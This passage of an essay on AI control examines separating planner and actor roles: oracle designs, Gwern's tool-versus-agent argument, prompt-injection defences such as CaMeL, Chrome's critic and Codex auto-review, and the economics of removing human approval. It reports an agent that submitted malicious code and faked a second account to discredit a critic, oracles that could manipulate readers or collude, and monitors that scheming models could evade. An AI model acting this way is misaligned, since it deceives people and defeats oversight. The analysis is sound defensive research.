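Users can also defeat labels by copying untrusted text into their requests. Suppose a summary of the Acme invoice contains the attacker's account number, and the user types "Pay Acme at this account" and pastes the number. CaMeL then drops the number's untrusted label. CapLite would also accept the number, because it now appears in the request. Software could keep a label on pasted text, but not on a number that someone reads and retypes. This has the same effect as boundary laundering between agents.

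A misaligned planner that lacks permission to change some software may also only need to persuade someone who has it. An agent tried this without success in the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026. Across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, the institute found 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and submitted malicious code to a public project. It then created a second account to pose as a human user and endorse the code.

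The project's maintainer could accept the code, but the agent could not. According to SC Media, a student warned the maintainer that the submission would install malware, and the agent used its fake account to try to discredit the student. The agent had internet access, so it could do far more than give advice. But any system able to send messages could have asked the maintainer to accept the code. The attack failed because someone outside the exchange read the code, which is a good argument for having a reviewer who doesn't depend on the planner's account of its own work.

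### The counterfactual oracle

A designer can try to remove the oracle's incentive to influence the reader instead of relying on the reader's judgment. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for this. It assumes that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that it would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it.

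The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure". If an erasure happens, people never see the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true result and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Its reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

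where *o* is the answer, *F* is the true value of whatever the question asks about, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. S is a scoring rule whose expected value is highest when *o* is the oracle's honest estimate of *F*. One such rule is −(F − o)², which penalizes the square of the error.

The oracle is rewarded only when *o* is erased, so it does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads *o*. It gains nothing from an answer that would persuade its readers, because its reward is already zero by the time they see it.

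Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with companies whose profits depend on what the oracle predicts. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody reads the prediction. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × prediction

The table compares two predictions.

| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Score if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
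|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 6 | −20.25 | 10.5 |

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that number makes it come true. The counterfactual oracle does best to predict 6. When the researchers trained a small neural network this way on 26 such companies, its error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones.

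The design therefore gives up accuracy about the world in which people use its answers. Sometimes people want this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to make the prediction false by responding to it. But the oracle can't forecast what will happen if people follow its advice.

The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can check. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to arrange to test the treatment even when an erasure hides the oracle's answer. People also lose the erased answers, and they must not put the same question to another oracle, because if the first oracle predicted that they would, its answer would depend on how people would react to the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the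 world model that the system uses for planning, so real users need not lose any answers.

This design is a poor fit for writing plans, because a plan that nobody reads isn't carried out and so produces no result to score. An automatic system could carry out the unread plans, but the planner's reward would then depend on its plans' effects on the world, including on the system that scores them. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring. Their argument also applies only to a system that pursues the reward they describe. A trained model that had acquired some other aim could still use a published answer to advance it.

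### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle may predict that people will read its answer, but it has to choose from a short list they have checked in advance. In the simplest version, it can say only yes or no. It can't explain its answer, so it can't overwhelm the reader with claims the way the AI did in the debates.

Suppose the list names five companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week. The oracle could receive the reward

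R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. Choosing the best performer earns 1, the second best earns 0.75 and the worst earns 0.

This reward has to depend only on the current answer. If the oracle also cared about later rewards, it might give a series of answers that were harmless individually but dangerous together. Splitting a question between two oracles creates the same risk. Choosing among 1,024 answers takes ten bits, and designers who considered at most five bits safe might ask each oracle for half. The two oracles could then cooperate to deliver a dangerous message, unless people can verify the first half and settle its reward before asking for the second.

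The oracle can still influence events through the item it chooses. If it names a company, investors may buy the shares and raise the price. The design therefore works best when publishing an answer would not change which answer is best. It can also handle some questions that have no obvious test of success. For example, people could ask which research project to fund, fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

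The main drawback for planning is that the oracle can only choose among plans that people have already written. Human review does come at a better time than it does with permission requests, because people can study a short list without a program waiting for their approval. But they still have to recognize harmful options when they write the list, and they may have no good options to include for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

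## Why developers merge the roles again

Tool AI and the low-bandwidth oracle both leave the last step to a person, so the work can go no faster than that person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that this makes such designs unstable, because people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, even if tools are safer. Gwern's reasons are that agents are worth more because they act without waiting for people, and that they become more capable because they can choose what to observe, compute and learn from. LessWrong's *Tool AI* page lists a link to the essay from May 2019, years before companies sold coding agents.

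### Waiting for people

The economic part relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. Speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. If people take a share *h* of the time and the software becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*. Gwern's example is a trading program in which a human overseer causes half the delay. However good the program gets, it can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

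Developers have more reason to remove the person who approves an agent's actions as models improve, even if that person is as useful as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent works on a task for 60 minutes and its user spends another 15 minutes approving actions. Without the approvals, the agent would finish 25% more tasks in the same time. If a new model does the same work in 6 minutes and the approvals still take 15, dropping them cuts the total from 21 minutes to 6, and the agent finishes three and a half times as many tasks.

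Gwern expects the person to become less useful as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with a program's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. But chess players soon learn from their results whether they are helping, while a company that pays invoices may take much longer to find out whether its clerk was catching errors.

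The delays are easy to see in coding tools. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes two tests in which a code editor's agent, in its default mode, stopped 9 and 13 times to ask for permission, including every time it checked a word count. Anthropic reports that among business customers who have adopted its coding agent's automatic approval, the people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. That matches the first half of the invented example, but Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random, so those who chose automatic approval may already have been more productive. More pull requests also do not always mean more useful software.

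This part of the argument applies to people, but many splits don't need a person at every step. CaMeL's interpreter needs one only when a policy check fails, though it completes fewer tasks, uses more tokens and takes longer to run. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current information-flow control methods slow agents down enough to limit their use where a quick response matters. Better engineering can reduce that delay, but the time people need to read will not fall much.

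### Learning by acting

Gwern considers the second part more important. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing, and a training process can choose its own examples. An image classifier trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn to answer "dog" every time, and it would do better if it could select more photos of cats. On a simple problem, a learner that picks its examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reach an error rate of ε, instead of 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 10 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

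A system that acts in the world can also produce data that nobody has collected. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips an object, so recordings of its movements contain little information about gripping. A robot can learn to grip by trying a movement, measuring how close it came and trying again. AlphaGo began by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

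Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also considers only performance on the task and leaves out the harm a system can do by acting wrongly, which is the reason people preferred tools.

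Most of the choices on Gwern's list don't require power over anything outside the system. Nearly every modern language model uses attention, the mechanism that concentrates on parts of the input, and it helps a planner without tools as much as it helps an agent. Learning by trial and error does require actions, but the model can take them in a simulator, and developers can then deploy it in a system that only lets it write plans. This part of the argument therefore supports training planners by trial and error more than it supports giving them tools once deployed. Such training still has a drawback, because rewarding a planner for results teaches it to aim at them. A planner that gets no feedback after deployment also completes fewer tasks, as the tests of computer use and agent teams showed.

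Developers in 2026 act as if Gwern is right about training. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes reinforcement learning from long interactions, intended to improve planning and self-correction. Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, trained a model in a simulated shop, where it had to talk to customers, follow store policy and call tools. Its average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.44 in one preliminary run.

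*ToolSpace* (2026) gives more detail on the mixture of methods. Its researchers trained three models, the largest with 744 billion parameters, on 34,376 worked examples and only 653 tasks for reinforcement learning. To choose those tasks, they had a mid-sized model attempt each candidate 16 times and kept the ones it solved once or twice, because a model learns little from tasks it always or never solves. This supports Gwern's point about choosing data, although here the researchers, not the model, chose the tasks. The numbers of examples and tasks don't show how much each method contributed, since a model can practise one task many times.

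None of these projects compared an agent with a tool that had the same resources. They show what developers believe will work, but not whether a model trained mostly to predict, such as LawZero's proposed Scientist AI, could perform nearly as well as an agent.

### How the 2012 forecast turned out

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described having guessed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about the risks of advanced AI, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. Getting to know researchers in the field undermined that guess. Karnofsky retreated from using the distinction as reassurance, which is not quite the same as withdrawing the 2012 forecast.

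In April 2023, when most people used language models through a chat window, West (2023) asked readers to judge the two sides in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* One commenter on LessWrong credited Karnofsky with anticipating something like generative AI so early, but thought Gwern was winning because developers were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. Another pointed out that chatbots interpret requests with common sense. In Soares's 2017 illustration, a machine told to fill a cauldron goes to destructive extremes to make sure it is full, but the commenter thought a robot running a language model would simply fill it. If so, a system can become an agent without interpreting instructions as literally as early writers feared, though the commenter still took deception and the pursuit of power seriously.

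By late 2026, the forecast had proved wrong for the leading systems. Their developers train them to use tools and advertise how long they can work alone. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use its own agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. According to The Decoder, new users let that agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. In November, China Daily's *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had unveiled an architecture meant to give agents more autonomy.

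Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it. The same model can answer in a chat window or run in a tool loop, depending on the software around it. The mistake was to expect people to leave it in the chat window because they could. Even Google Maps is a less clear example of the separation than it looked, because, as Gwern points out, so many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse, so the advice works much like an action.

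*How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026), a retrospective that relies on assessments by Claude models, concludes that Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI risk was mostly right about the problem but mostly wrong about the technology. Karnofsky's 2012 essay described systems much like early chatbots but misjudged what people would do with them.

### When a firm keeps the split

A simple model shows why a firm might give up a split that is worth having. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which the split lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure, *L* the total loss from such a failure, *s* the share of that loss that the firm itself would bear, and *C* the yearly value that the split costs the firm in lost tasks, computing and customers. A firm that considers only its own money keeps the split if

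*s* × Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

In an invented example, a company sells an agent that handles payments. Splitting the roles costs the company $1.5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious failure from 5% to 1%. A failure costs everyone affected a total of $100 million, so the split prevents an expected loss of $4 million a year (4% of $100 million). For society as a whole, the split is well worth its cost.

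| Share of the loss that falls on the company | Expected loss the split saves the company | The company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.0 million | Keep the split |
| 50% | $2.0 million | Keep it |
| 20% | $0.8 million | Drop it |
| 5% | $0.2 million | Drop it |

Dropping the split benefits the company only if it bears less than 37.5% of the resulting losses, which is the $1.5 million it gains divided by the $4 million total loss. If it bears 20%, it comes out $0.7 million a year ahead, while its customers and other people lose $3.2 million.

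The gap between a split's benefit to society and its benefit to the firm is widest for the worst failures, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a split lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which reduces society's expected losses by $100 million a year. A firm with $1 billion in assets would reduce its own expected losses by at most $1 million a year, so it would drop the split if it cost $1.5 million a year.

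The firm also has to estimate Δ*p*, and it may not think the danger is real. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, rejected the idea that AI developers all want to slow down but feel forced to race (80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). Some developers don't believe in the risks, and others may accept them. An agreement among competitors would lower *C*, because no firm would lose customers to a rival without the split, but it wouldn't raise the estimate of a firm that puts Δ*p* close to zero.

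The benefit of a check against prompt injection varies greatly between products. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access, and 5.83% when a second model reviewed its actions. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded without extra safeguards, so a reviewer could have prevented almost nothing. The testers had optimized the attacks against an older Claude model that was not in the comparison, so a determined attacker might do better.

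### Partial splits in products

Google Chrome is the best-known product that borrows from the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the planner still reads web pages, so hostile text can hijack it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks every action the planner proposes. It sees a description of the action but not the page, and vetoes the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal.

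If a web page hijacks the planner while the user is shopping for a T-shirt, the critic has good reason to veto a visit to the user's email account. It has much less evidence for vetoing a T-shirt from a fraudulent seller, because the user did ask to buy a T-shirt. A hijacked planner can also influence how the proposed action looks to the critic. Parker therefore claims only that web content cannot poison the critic *directly*.

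Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. In the full design, a gating function that never reads untrusted pages keeps one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Google first released a simpler version with only the second list. Ordinary code prevents the model from making up web addresses, because these could carry private data to an attacker. The agent asks the user before it signs in with a saved password or visits a banking site, and it is meant to do so before it buys something or sends a message.

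Microsoft's agent-building toolkit includes a stricter separation called FIDES, but Microsoft describes it as experimental and developers must turn it on. FIDES then hides untrusted text from the planner by default, but it treats any tool the developer forgot to label as trusted and public. Microsoft suggests leaving FIDES out of prototypes if labelling would slow the work. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, users of Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, can also try label checking by setting a special flag. The checks cover only some of the tools on GitHub's own server and none on other servers.

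### Taking the person out

Coding agents increasingly act without human involvement. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a mode of its agent Codex in which a second Codex agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times.

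Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate because training pushes the main agent to finish its task, and the agent may come to treat approval as another obstacle. They warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company itself uses the same combination of a sandbox and automatic review.

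Anthropic first made automatic approval the default for individuals and small teams, and stopped charging them for the tokens its classifier uses. It briefly left large organizations on manual approval so that their administrators could review the change. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start in automatic mode in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan.

GitHub has moved more cautiously. Its Copilot agent writes code, and automated workflows then test it, sometimes with access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub lets administrators run those workflows without a person's approval, to work faster "despite the risks" (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In September, it announced that Copilot could also approve proposed code (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). In both cases, approval is still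 left to a person by default.

| System | Can untrusted text reach the planner? | What checks its actions | Is this the default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's agent | Yes | A critic that cannot see the page, site limits, and the user for sensitive steps | Yes |
| Microsoft's toolkit with FIDES | Not unless the planner or developer reveals it | Labels and policies | No |
| Claude Code in automatic mode | Yes | A classifier | Yes |
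| Codex with Auto-review | Yes | A sandbox and a second agent | No |

The companies have mostly kept the checks but stopped having people do them. But few had ever kept untrusted text away from the planner, and models usually do the new checks. Codex reviews Codex, and Google built Chrome's critic on Gemini, the same model family as the planner, so a checker may share a misaligned planner's faults.

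### Reasons to keep a boundary

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain. Some of that pressure now favours separating the roles. Microsoft presents information-flow control as a way to give agents more autonomy, because the software interrupts the user only when an action would break a rule. A company can therefore reduce approval requests by adding labels and policies instead of removing every check.

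Stronger planners also lower the cost of separation. In the tests of agent teams, the two strongest models lost much less from CaMeL's restrictions than most of the others. If *C* in the invented example fell from $1.5 million to $0.6 million, even the company that bears 20% of the loss would keep the roles separate. However, stronger models also tend to resist injections better, which lowers Δ*p*, though this doesn't help if the planner's own aims are wrong. Progress in AI therefore doesn't clearly favour either choice.

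Privacy gives companies a reason to track data even when there is no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some unread emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. An agent that has read both emails might try to help by telling Marco the figures. The labels prevent this because Marco is not a permitted reader of Priya's email.

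*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) also protects private data from the company that runs the model. Its interpreter checks for the user's permission before sharing private data with any outside service, including the planner. If the planner needs to see a result before it can continue, the interpreter checks for permission to share that result, and the planner then writes a new plan. A user might want this protection even if no attacker could hijack the planner.

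Business customers can give developers a financial reason to provide security. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) promotes Chrome's critic and site limits to corporate IT departments, along with a paid product that applies a company's data rules to its agents. In the model, a customer who pays extra for the split lowers *C*. But these customers are mainly buying protection for their own data, so they have less reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers.

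Liability changes *s* instead. If courts made the company in the example pay half of the loss from a failure instead of a fifth, it would keep the split without anyone telling it how to design an agent. This works only for failures that a victim can trace to the company and that the company can afford to pay for. Records help with tracing. Microsoft recommends FIDES to developers who need an audit trail for compliance, because it logs the labels and the policy decision for every call.

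A law can also require a person to take part in decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Such a rule keeps a person between the plan and the action even when the firm would save money by removing them. But a firm under pressure to work quickly may give that person hundreds of decisions a day, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands even though they were formally in control.
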